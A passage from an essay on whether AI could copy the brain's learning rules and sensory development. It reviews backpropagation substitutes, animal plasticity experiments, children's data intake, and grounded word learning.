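Let x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, so that h = 0.5 and y = 1. If the correct output is 2, the output error is 2 − 1 = 1. The algorithm passes this error back through w2 to find the error of the hidden cell, then updates both weights:

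hidden error = w2 × output error = 2 × 1 = 2

Δw2 = η × output error × h = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05

Δw1 = η × hidden error × x = 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2

The new output is 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, so one step has removed over 40% of the error. In a larger network, each hidden cell adds up the errors of all the cells it feeds, weighted by the connections to them, and multiplies the total by the slope of its own response.

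Bostrom was right that training took longer as networks grew, but he underestimated how much faster chips, larger datasets and better network designs would help. AlexNet, the image classifier that won over many researchers in 2012, already had about 650,000 artificial neurons. Bostrom also asked where the detailed error signals would come from outside a few well-defined tasks. For language, they come from the text itself, because the network predicts the next word and the text always contains the correct answer.

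### Why the brain can't run it as written

In the example, the hidden cell's error depended on w2, the strength of its forward connection to the output. A real synapse carries signals mainly one way, so to send the error back, the brain would need a second connection in the other direction and would have to keep the two exactly equal in strength as they changed. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. It applies to every layer of connections except the first, because the error never has to travel back through that layer.

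Timing is another difficulty. A computer runs the network forwards, stores the activity of every cell, and then stops processing new input while it sends the errors back. A brain receives input constantly, and there is little sign that the cortex alternates between forward and backward phases. The error also has to reach the right synapse at the right moment. In *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025) modelled activity and weights that change continuously, and found that learning fails if the incoming signal has faded by the time the error arrives.

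Finally, errors can be negative, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, treat this as one of the weaker objections, perhaps because a cell could signal a negative error by firing below its usual rate. They worry more that backpropagation sends errors through a separate channel without affecting neural activity, whereas feedback in the brain does affect it.

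These objections rule out the textbook algorithm, but some other process could still change synapses in roughly the same way, and theorists have proposed several.

### Random feedback

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, found that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through random weights that never change.

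The small network above shows why this can work. Suppose the feedback weight is −0.5 instead of 2, so that even its sign is wrong. At first, w1 moves in the wrong direction and the output falls, eventually to about −1.4. But once w1 drops below zero, the hidden cell's activity becomes negative, which makes w2 fall as well. After about 30 updates, the output is within 1% of the target, with w1 near −1.9 and w2 near −1.1. The forward weight now has the same sign as the random feedback weight, so the errors sent back move w1 in the right direction.

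This process breaks down in deep networks. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, examined a hundred successive updates to the last of four convolutional layers. The updates covered nearly 100 independent directions with backpropagation but fewer than 20 with feedback alignment, too few for the forward weights to align with the feedback weights. An optimiser that spreads each update more evenly across directions raised accuracy on small photographs from 58.3% to 69.8%. Another partial remedy is to give each feedback weight the same sign as the corresponding forward weight, but not the same size. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that this variant came close to backpropagation on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. But the brain would need some way to keep the signs matched.

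### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Predictive coding began as a theory of the cortex. As *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026) summarises it, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and only the errors in those predictions travel upwards. When engineers use the idea to classify images, they usually turn it around, so that each layer predicts the next one up. The network then adjusts its activity to minimise

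E = ½ × the sum of (activity − predicted activity)² over all cells.

Suppose the output in the example is held at its target of 2. The input predicts a value of 0.5 for the hidden cell, but the hidden cell would need a value of 1 to predict the output correctly. The total error is smallest when the hidden cell settles at 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.4 there and 0.2 at the output. Each weight then changes by η times the activity of the sending cell times the error of the receiving cell, so w1 rises by 0.04 and w2 by 0.018. Both changes use only local information, and the errors affect the cells' activity as feedback in the brain does. However, the hidden cell can settle at the right value only if the output error comes back to it multiplied by w2. Predictive coding therefore still needs matching connections, unless the brain can learn them.

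Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, applies to any network that settles into a state of minimum energy. The network settles once on its own and once while a weak force, of strength β, pulls the output towards the target. The weight change depends on the difference between the two states, divided by β. In the same small network, with β = 0.01, this gives about 1.90 for the hidden cell's error, while backpropagation gives the exact value of 2. Comparing the results of pulling the output towards the target and away from it gives 2.005. The estimate becomes exact as β approaches zero.

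Either method would require the brain to take time to settle. Bartunov and colleagues doubt that an animal that has to react quickly can wait for its brain to settle once, let alone to settle twice and compare the results.

### Errors in dendrites

Neurons might avoid separate phases by keeping the two kinds of signal in different parts of the cell. In a 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the brain*, Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that feedback might slightly change the activity of neurons, and that synapses could learn from the difference. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have a shape that would suit this separation. Their basal dendrites, near the cell body, receive much of their input from lower areas, while their apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the cortex, receive much of theirs from higher areas. If the apical dendrites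 indicate that the cell should have been more active than it was, that mismatch could serve as its error signal while the cell keeps doing its normal work.

In *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) propose instead that separate neurons carry errors. This fits many recordings, in several species, of cells that respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected. But a cell that responds to surprise doesn't necessarily guide changes in other cells. To show that it does, experimenters have to connect its signal to later changes in particular cells or synapses.

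### What experiments on animals show

The clearest new rule comes from the hippocampus, where neurons called place cells fire only when the animal is in a certain location. Bittner and colleagues (2017) recorded from these cells while mice ran on a treadmill. Occasionally a long burst of electrical activity, called a plateau potential, spread through a cell's dendrites, and afterwards the cell fired at the place where the plateau had occurred. The researchers could produce the same effect by injecting current. A single plateau was sometimes enough, and it strengthened synapses that were active up to several seconds before or after it.

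Neither Hebb's rule nor spike timing can explain this. Most of the strengthened synapses had not helped to make the cell fire, and by the formula above, an input two seconds before a spike would have no measurable effect. The rule looks more like reward learning, because an eligibility trace lasts until a later signal. But this signal arises in the individual cell, and it can create a memory from one experience.

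Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) found that even a single neuron can follow more than one learning rule. They tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. On the basal dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell fired, as Hebb would have predicted. On the apical dendrites, they tended to strengthen if they were active together with neighbouring synapses. Stopping the cells from firing disrupted learning on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones. The result fits the idea that the two sets of dendrites have different functions, although it doesn't show that the apical ones carry error signals.

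Francioni and colleagues looked for such errors directly in a study released in 2023. They trained mice to rotate a striped pattern on a screen using only the activity of a few neurons in the cortex. Activity in one group of four or five cells turned the pattern towards the target, and activity in another group turned it away. The experimenters therefore knew what each cell should do, which is almost never true in ordinary learning. Signals in the apical dendrites reflected reward and error, and their sign depended on the cell's group. These signals also predicted how the cell's activity would change as the mouse learned.

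A single global signal such as δ can't do this, so the finding is good evidence that cortical neurons receive individual signals. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation, because most proposed substitutes also give each cell its own signal. The cells in this task also controlled the screen directly, whereas backpropagation is most useful for cells several steps away from the output. Nobody has shown that the cortex sends those cells accurate error signals.

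Indirect evidence also suggests that the brain may use an algorithm similar to backpropagation. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, note that networks trained with backpropagation come to respond to images much as the visual cortex does. But other methods can produce the same resemblance. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, trained a predictive network on videos without letting errors pass between its levels, then compared it with two standard vision models in seven areas of the human visual cortex. It matched brain scans significantly better than the standard models in 7 of the 14 comparisons and was never significantly worse. Two versions that followed the classic theory of predictive coding more closely did worse than the standard models in most comparisons.

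### Whether there are only two or three rules

The brain has more than three known learning rules if each finding is counted separately. Besides Hebbian learning, spike timing and reward, they include the plateau rule in the hippocampus, the neighbour rule on apical dendrites and the process that stops weights from growing without limit. The cerebellum has another. Each Purkinje cell receives a single powerful input that seems to signal errors in movement, and this input weakens the synapses that were active just before.

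Bostrom's guess is more plausible if we count general forms of learning rules. Several of these rules multiply a trace of recent activity at the synapse by a second signal that determines whether and how the weight changes. The second signal may be dopamine, a plateau or an error from the cerebellum's special input. The brain could therefore have one flexible template with different settings for different cells. But to implement it, an engineer would need to know what the second signal is in the cortex, which cells compute it and how long the trace lasts. Almost three decades after Bostrom's paper, neuroscientists still can't answer those questions for that part of the brain, which matters most to his argument.

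### Brain-like rules at scale

Researchers don't know which learning rule the brain uses, but they can test whether the candidates are powerful enough. Bartunov and colleagues were the first to try several of them on ImageNet, and the results were poor. Feedback alignment identified the main object in 6.9% of test pictures, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation in the same network. Methods that send back a target for each layer instead of an error got less than 2%. Every method scored lower than it would have in a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, which applies identical weights at every position in the picture. The team avoided this because neurons have no known way of keeping their weights identical. With identical weights, backpropagation reached 36.1%.

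Since then, the best substitutes for backpropagation have nearly matched it on this task. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports a result within 1.5 percentage points of backpropagation's. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) improves a method that sends the output error straight to every layer. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (E P and Srinivasan, 2025) reports accuracy comparable to backpropagation's on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with ten categories.

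There are also results for language. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided much larger transformers into blocks, each of which learns from its own predictions. The table gives language results as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words (or pieces of words) the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

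| Study and method | Task | Network | Result | Backpropagation or exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerjan and colleagues, equilibrium propagation | ImageNet | 10 layers | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Lin and colleagues, direct feedback | ImageNet | Small vision transformer, 3 modules | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, direct feedback | ImageNet | 32 layers, 3 modules | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| E P and Srinivasan, equilibrium propagation | CIFAR-10 | 13 layers | 93.9% | Comparable |
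| Salvatori and Forasassi, predictive coding | Wikipedia text | 8.7 million weights | Perplexity 110.8 | 112.6 |
| Moon and colleagues, local blocks | Educational web text | 400 million weights, 2 blocks | Perplexity 11.5 | 11.2 |

Some of these methods are less brain-like than they sound. Lin's team still used ordinary backpropagation inside each module, and Moon's team used it inside each block. Both methods did worse when the network was divided into more parts. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer network trained with Lin's method scored 85.4% when split into four modules and 81.5% when split into sixteen, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation through the whole network. In Moon's language models, the gap with backpropagation more than doubled when the team used four blocks instead of two. The later blocks barely improved on what they received, apparently because each block had learned to predict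 the next word by itself rather than to produce output that later blocks could use.

Salvatori and Forasassi use predictive coding throughout, and their model matches an identical one trained with exact gradients. But each update takes 150 to 400 steps of a numerical method that relies on second derivatives, which a brain is unlikely to perform. The model is also tiny and learned from only 48 million tokens, or pieces of words. They say predictive coding is usually limited to about seven layers, beyond which the early layers receive almost no error signal. To get around this, they join a few layers into a loop and let activity circulate.

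Kerjan and colleagues' result is the strongest, because it uses full-size photographs and no backpropagation. Their best version compares two settled states, which they admit is hard to justify biologically. A simpler version that needs only one settled state scored 65.3%. Both versions still use matching feedback weights and convolution. Feedback alignment, which doesn't need matching weights, performs much worse. Boeshertz's team raised its ImageNet score from 0.1% to 20.2% in AlexNet, a network that reached about 60% with backpropagation in 2012.

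Purely Hebbian methods have also improved, but mostly on small tasks. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) reports 81.1% on CIFAR-10 and 40.3% on a reduced, 200-category version of ImageNet. Predictive coding networks had already reached about 55% on the same ImageNet task. On CIFAR-10, a combination of local rules in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) came within 5.7 points of a network of the same size trained with backpropagation. Hebbian learning alone contributed only about half of the improvement over fixed filters.

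Across these studies, methods do better the more closely their weight changes resemble those of backpropagation. This makes it more plausible that the cortex approximates backpropagation, since it must have some way to learn difficult things. It also means that engineers do not yet have a reason to switch to any of the substitutes.

### Whether AI needs the brain's rule

An engineer could conclude that the brain's learning rule no longer matters. Bostrom wanted a rule that would work in a very large network, and backpropagation does. Much of the difficulty in the substitutes for backpropagation comes from limits that apply to neurons but not to chips. A computer can read a weight in either direction and store activity indefinitely, so it gains nothing from avoiding these steps unless the hardware changes. Several of the groups above hope the hardware will change, because local rules could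 suit low-power analogue chips or training spread across many weakly connected machines.

On the other hand, people keep learning throughout life, often from one or two examples, while networks trained with backpropagation tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, now known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. The same weights stored both skills, and nothing in the second round of training protected the first skill. Benchmarks such as ImageNet can't reveal this weakness, because the network sees the same pictures repeatedly in random order.

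There is some evidence that a different rule, predictive coding, would help. In a 2024 paper, Song and colleagues used the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections behind the expectation of sound, and because the expectation of smell shares some of them, it weakens too. In predictive coding, the network's activity settles before any weights change, and the network can compensate to preserve the expectation of smell. In small simulations, Song's team found that this let networks learn from fewer examples and forget less. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) derives a similar reduction in interference mathematically, but for networks whose cells respond in proportion to their input.

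However, this benefit depends on the rule being different from backpropagation, while the best results at scale come from making it almost the same. Kerjan's networks learn from very weak pulls on the output, which change the weights in nearly the same way as backpropagation does, so there is little reason to expect them to forget less than networks trained with backpropagation. None of the studies in the table trained a network on one task after another, so they don't show whether a large network would keep the advantage found in small simulations.

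The brain's ability to keep learning may also depend less on its synaptic rules than on how its parts work together. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new. The plateau rule fits the fast half of this scheme. Engineers can copy the scheme and still use backpropagation. They store old examples and mix them with new ones during training, which reduces forgetting. Slowing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did in 2017, also reduces forgetting.

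Learning from a few examples doesn't always require a new learning rule either. A large language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing any weights, because its earlier training taught it how to use such examples. It loses what it learned when the prompt is gone, unless something saves it. People keep what they learn from a single event, and reproducing this in a machine seems to be more a problem of memory than of working out which connections caused an error.

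On present evidence, backpropagation is good enough for the principles-only route, and the brain is more likely to be useful as a guide to memory than as a source of a better learning rule. That could change if someone trained two large networks on a long series of tasks without replay, one with backpropagation and one with a brain-like rule, and the brain-like one remembered clearly more. The builders of an emulation, however, can't substitute backpropagation for the brain's real rule. Doing so would change the copy's synapses in ways the original brain never would have, and the copy could drift further from the original as it learned.

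## How much sensory input a mind needs

A brain-like system needs something to learn from, whatever learning rule it follows. Bostrom considered this the easiest of his four requirements to meet because cameras and microphones were already available. He was right about the equipment, but it is less clear that a mind needs rich sensory input to develop, or that it would develop if it had such input.

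### What a child takes in

By machine standards, children learn language from very few words. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately generous upper limit for a child who hears 100 words per minute, 12 hours a day, until the age of four:

100 × 60 × 12 × 365 × 4 ≈ 105 million words.

Language models now train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, which reports on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimates that language models receive roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as children. The ratio is higher for the largest models. A model trained on 10^13 tokens has processed about 7.5 × 10^12 words, more than 70,000 times as many as the four-year-old could have heard.

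Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company, argues that this comparison leaves out most of the child's data. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out his calculation line by line. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre carries 10 bytes per second, the total is

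16,000 × 3,600 × (2 × 10^6) × 10 ≈ 10^15 bytes.

At two bytes per token, the model's text comes to 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has taken in about 50 times as much. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun using the same totals.

The weak point in LeCun's estimate is the figure of 10 bytes per second for each optic nerve fibre. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate that a spike carries about 2 bits and that very strong stimuli can drive the fibres at an average of 50 spikes per second. That makes 100 bits, or 12.5 bytes, per fibre per second, so LeCun's figure would require the optic nerve to run close to full capacity for four years. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 megabits per second, or just over 1 byte per fibre. LeCun has also lowered his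 own figure. In a 2026 talk, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put a four-year-old's visual input at about 10^14 bytes, roughly the same as all the text on the internet. This implies about 1 byte per fibre per second and removes most of the child's advantage in data.

| | Words | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech a child hears by age four, high estimate | 10^8 | 6 × 10^8 |
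| Training text of a large language model | 7.5 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^13 |
| Signals from both eyes by age four | | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The range for the model's text depends on whether one counts tokens at two bytes each or words at about six characters each.

Bytes measure the size of a signal, which may have little to do with how much can be learned from it. A child who stares at a kitchen wall for a minute receives nearly the same pattern hundreds of times. LeCun agrees that video is redundant but sees this as an advantage, because a system that learns by predicting what comes next can only learn from signals with some regularity. Text is also redundant, since an English character is usually stored in 8 bits but carries only about 1 bit of information. Nobody knows how to convert a byte of vision into an equivalent amount of text, so the table can't show whether children have better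 learning rules than machines or just more data.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister compare how much information the senses take in with how much people express in their behaviour. The cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second. An expert typist produces two five-character words per second, and each character carries 1 bit, which makes 10 bits per second. Other tasks give similar results. Someone who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds has picked out one of about 2^65 arrangements, or 12 bits per second. Reading and speech reach around 30 to 45 bits per second, but the senses still collect tens of millions of times as much information as behaviour expresses. At 10 bits per second, everything a child did in four years would fit into about 70 megabytes.

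The figure of 10 bits per second does not show that a mind can manage with that little input. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. The typist still has to find the relevant 10 bits in a much larger stream of input, and must have learned how to do so.

Zheng and Meister argue that even this kind of learning absorbs very little. They consider kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and so saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Their visual cortex changed as a result, but even if it adapted perfectly, the kittens learned only

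log2(180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2 bits.

The same holds for other general statistics of a scene, because they are much the same in every part of the visual field.

But learning a few bits of information can take a lot of evidence. Estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, to within about one percentage point, takes some 2,500 flips, although the answer fits in seven bits. A kitten may likewise have to see a great many edges to learn its two bits. Recognising thousands of objects also requires knowing much more than which angles are common.

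### Growing up without sight or hearing

Blind people show more directly that LeCun's 10^14 bytes of visual data are not essential to intelligence. About seven in eight of the nerve fibres that carry sight, hearing and touch come from the eyes. Yet children who are born blind and have no other disability generally develop normal intelligence and language, though they often reach for objects and crawl later than sighted children.

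Blind children learn much of what visual words mean. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who understood "look" as an instruction to explore with her hands. When they told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children of her age tilted their heads back even when blindfolded. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that adults born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way, such as about which kinds of object should all be the same colour and why. They seem to have learned this mostly from what other people say.

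A person can develop a capable mind without sight or hearing, the two senses that Bostrom's cameras and microphones would replace. Turing cited Helen Keller, but she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Marie Heurtin, born in 1885 and reportedly deaf and blind from birth, is stronger evidence. Nuns in France taught her to sign into the hand and to read Braille. Such successes depended on patient teaching, and many people born deafblind develop far less language, often because the illness that made them deafblind also damaged their brains.

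Touch may be harder to do without than sight or hearing, and no one is known to have grown up lacking all three. A deafblind child still receives a lot of data through touch. Corniani and Saal (2020) estimate that about 230,000 fibres carry touch from the skin. At 1 byte per second each, they would deliver about 10^13 bytes in four years, not far below the size of a language model's training text. The true figure must be lower, since most of these fibres stop firing when nothing moves against the skin.

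Early language is also hard to replace. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues (2002) compared deaf adults who had learned sign language late in childhood. Those who had spoken a language before they became deaf signed well, while those who had grown up with almost no language did poorly. The brain seems able to take in language through the ears, eyes or skin, which fits the rewiring experiments on ferrets, but it needs some language early.

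### Control and company

Bostrom treated robot limbs as a way to add interaction. An experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) suggests that interaction may be part of how an animal learns to see. They put ten pairs of kittens, most of which had previously lived in the dark, into a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, connected by a bar to a gondola that carried the other kitten through the same movements. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

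In later tests, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered towards a table, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop. The passive kittens did none of these things reliably, even though they had received the same visual input. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lighted room, they passed the tests too, so the lack of control had delayed the skill without destroying their ability to learn it.

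The passive kittens may also have paid less attention. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens that could not walk around still learned to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch. Von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested 96 children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy, which prevents many of them from ever walking, and found that their average intelligence was normal. Most of these children could still speak, move their eyes and get other people to respond, so they had some control over what happened around them. These studies suggest that a mind can develop without walking, but they provide little evidence about whether it can develop without being able to influence anything.

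A lack of human contact does more lasting harm. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project followed 136 young children from Romanian orphanages. They could see and hear but had few toys and very little attention from adults. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster families. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others and 109 for local children who had always lived with their own families. A camera could give an AI plenty of sensory data, but it couldn't answer questions as an adult does for a child.

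Rich input is also not enough to produce a human mind if a system starts with the wrong architecture. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, with much of the input that a human child gets, and she learned to say about four words. A chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech, but apes that later learned signs or symbols did not develop anything like adult human language either.

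### Learning words from a child's camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on what one child saw and heard. They used 61 hours of recordings from a camera he wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1% of his waking experience and contain 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances.

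One part of their model turns a frame into a list of numbers, and the other part does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike otherwise. No one tells the model which object a word refers to. To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four frames and checked whether it chose the frame that matched the word.

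| Model | Accuracy on 22 familiar concepts |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Same model, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% |
| Same model, with an untrained visual part | 38.0% |
| Model trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% |

The result shows that simple association can teach a network many common nouns, without inborn assumptions about what words mean. But the test frames came from the child's own surroundings, and accuracy fell to 34.7% when the researchers used pictures of 64 kinds of object on white backgrounds. CLIP scored 99.4% on those pictures. A child who has learned "ball" at home can usually recognise a different ball in a picture book.

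Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children. The best models for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43% on 41 concepts, again choosing from four options. For the original child, using 3.5 times as much data raised accuracy on the 22 concepts from 56.9% to only 63.2%, perhaps because the extra videos showed more of the same home. The parents of the child whose model did worst often talked to each other about things that were off camera.

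A larger experiment was much less encouraging. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from young children's head cameras in *EgoBabyVLM*. They tested the models on rare words and grammar as well as common nouns. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%. When trained on a similar quantity of carefully captioned photographs instead, the same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9%.

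Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what people say to a baby and what the baby is looking at. On their scale from 0 to 1, the match between words and images was 0.012 for the head-camera recordings and 0.916 for the captioned images. To test this explanation, they mismatched some of the captions. The better model still scored 61.2% with three-quarters of the captions shuffled, but fell to chance when all were shuffled. So a model can cope with many wrong pairings if the remaining ones are clear, but the babies' recordings contain very few clear ones. Children can also use pointing and eye contact, and they can connect a word with something they saw a few seconds earlier.

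863 hours is only about a twentieth of one four-year-old's waking life, so more video might help. But a model trained on recordings also resembles the kitten in the gondola, because its input depends on movements it did not choose. It can't pick up a ball to see the other side or ask what something is called.

### Learning language from child-sized text

A network may not need vision to learn grammar. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. One test presents pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical detail, and the model must give the correct one a higher probability. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on vastly more text. *Right Tool,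 Right Job* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the best English score in the new multilingual contest was 80.75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models did less well on other abilities. In the 2025 round, few scored much above chance on a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, and all fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks. They also couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt, an ability that seems to appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Four-year-olds know a great deal about the world, and most of them did not learn it from 100 million words of text. These results suggest that a child-sized amount of text contains enough evidence to learn much of grammar but too little to learn common sense, at least with current methods.

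The comparison with children is loose in other ways. Only 29 million of the 100 million words in the standard collection are speech to children. The rest includes film subtitles, children's books and a simplified Wikipedia. Models may also go through the text ten times. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude that networks can learn robust grammatical patterns from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet in a way that a child plausibly could.

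Adding pictures has not helped. The 2025 contest for models that learn from both text and images had only one entry, which did worse than the organisers' own models. Lin and colleagues found that training on images never clearly improved a model's language. On the babies' transcripts, the model scored 72.4% before training on images and 71.4% after. This is consistent with the fact that blind children develop normal language, but it could also mean that nobody has found a good way to combine the two kinds of data.

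### Video and robots

Networks learn more about the physical world when they have enough video and a suitable task. LeCun argues that predicting every pixel of the next frame fails because too much of the detail is unpredictable. When a bottle falls, you can predict a splash but not the path of each drop. He proposes having the network predict an abstract description of the scene instead. Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested a model of this kind on pairs of clips, one of which broke a rule of everyday physics, such as by making an object vanish behind a screen. The impossible clips produced larger prediction errors, and even models trained on only a week of video did better than chance.

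Using such knowledge to act takes more data. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on over a million hours of internet video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could control a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data, moving unfamiliar objects to the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. Later that year, the robotics company Generalist reported that it had collected 270,000 hours of data on handling objects. These quantities make Bostrom's requirement look less trivial than it did. Cameras are cheap, but data that connects an action with its consequences is slow to collect because a robot has to perform each action in real time.

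### Whether text is second-hand experience

Language models pass exams, write software and solve difficult math problems, though they are trained mostly on text. Some people take this as proof that intelligence does not need senses. Others think that the models lack real understanding, or that they rely on knowledge humans gained through their senses.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended the sceptical view in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of them. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

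The octopus argument has fared badly as a prediction about what text-trained systems could do, since current models give sensible advice about bears. Text also reflects the structure of what it describes. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the relations between colour words inside models trained only on text partly matched the relations between colours that people perceive. For example, orange lies between red and yellow both in how people talk and in what they see. The octopus may have struggled because it heard only one conversation, whereas a language model is trained on text by millions of people who have met bears or read about them.

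The objection is still right that the models depend on human experience, since every description of a bear goes back to someone who saw one. The success of language models therefore shows that an individual system can reason about the visible world without sight, as a blind person can. It is not evidence that intelligence could develop in a world where nothing had ever had senses. Engineers need only the first claim to be true, because the human-written text already exists.

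Borrowing works less well for things that people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip an egg. LeCun points out that many tasks that are trivial for people are hard for machines, and his examples, such as household robots, mostly involve acting in the physical world. Text still helps with such tasks. In 2023, Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from text and images on the web and trained it further to control a robot. The model succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier system trained on robot data alone. Most leading language models now learn from images too, so their performance no longer clearly shows what a model can learn from text alone.

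A machine that imitates a newborn's brain couldn't start with text, because a newborn can't read. It would first need some experience to attach words to, and a teacher to connect the two. Helen Keller had both when Anne Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Engineers could skip this stage by training the network on text from the beginning, but they would then be imitating the brain's design without imitating how a child learns.

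### Whether an emulation needs a body

A copy of an adult brain would already include the effects of childhood experience, but it may still need a body to work. The original brain constantly received signals from the skin, muscles and organs, along with hormones in the blood, and its own commands changed what it sensed next. Without these inputs and this feedback, the copied circuits would operate under conditions that no living brain has experienced. Even mild sensory deprivation has strong effects. In experiments at McGill University in the 1950s, students lay in a quiet room wearing translucent goggles and padded cuffs. Most gave up within a few days, and many had hallucinations.

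Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a faithful emulation has to cover the whole body. They think its builders must at least turn light, sound and bodily signals such as hormones into inputs for the model, and turn the model's activity into speech or movement. Few current brain models do this consistently.

Supporters of emulation reply that the builders can supply a virtual body, as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed in their 2008 roadmap. It would need only a few million input fibres, compared with more than 10^14 synapses in the brain, so it should add little computation. It also would not have to be very accurate. People with locked-in syndrome can move little except their eyes and still think clearly, and those with a severed spinal cord lose sensation from most of the body without losing their intelligence. In dreams, the brain can produce rich experience while largely ignoring the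 senses.

These cases make it unlikely that a copied brain would need a perfect body, but they don't show that it could manage with no body at all. A locked-in patient still sees, hears and has a normal supply of hormones. Builders would have to find out which signals matter, and they could easily get this wrong, because an emulation's strange behavior could come from a flaw in the copied brain or in part of the simulated body, such as the stomach. Eon's virtual fly posed a similar problem because its controllers produced most of its walking.

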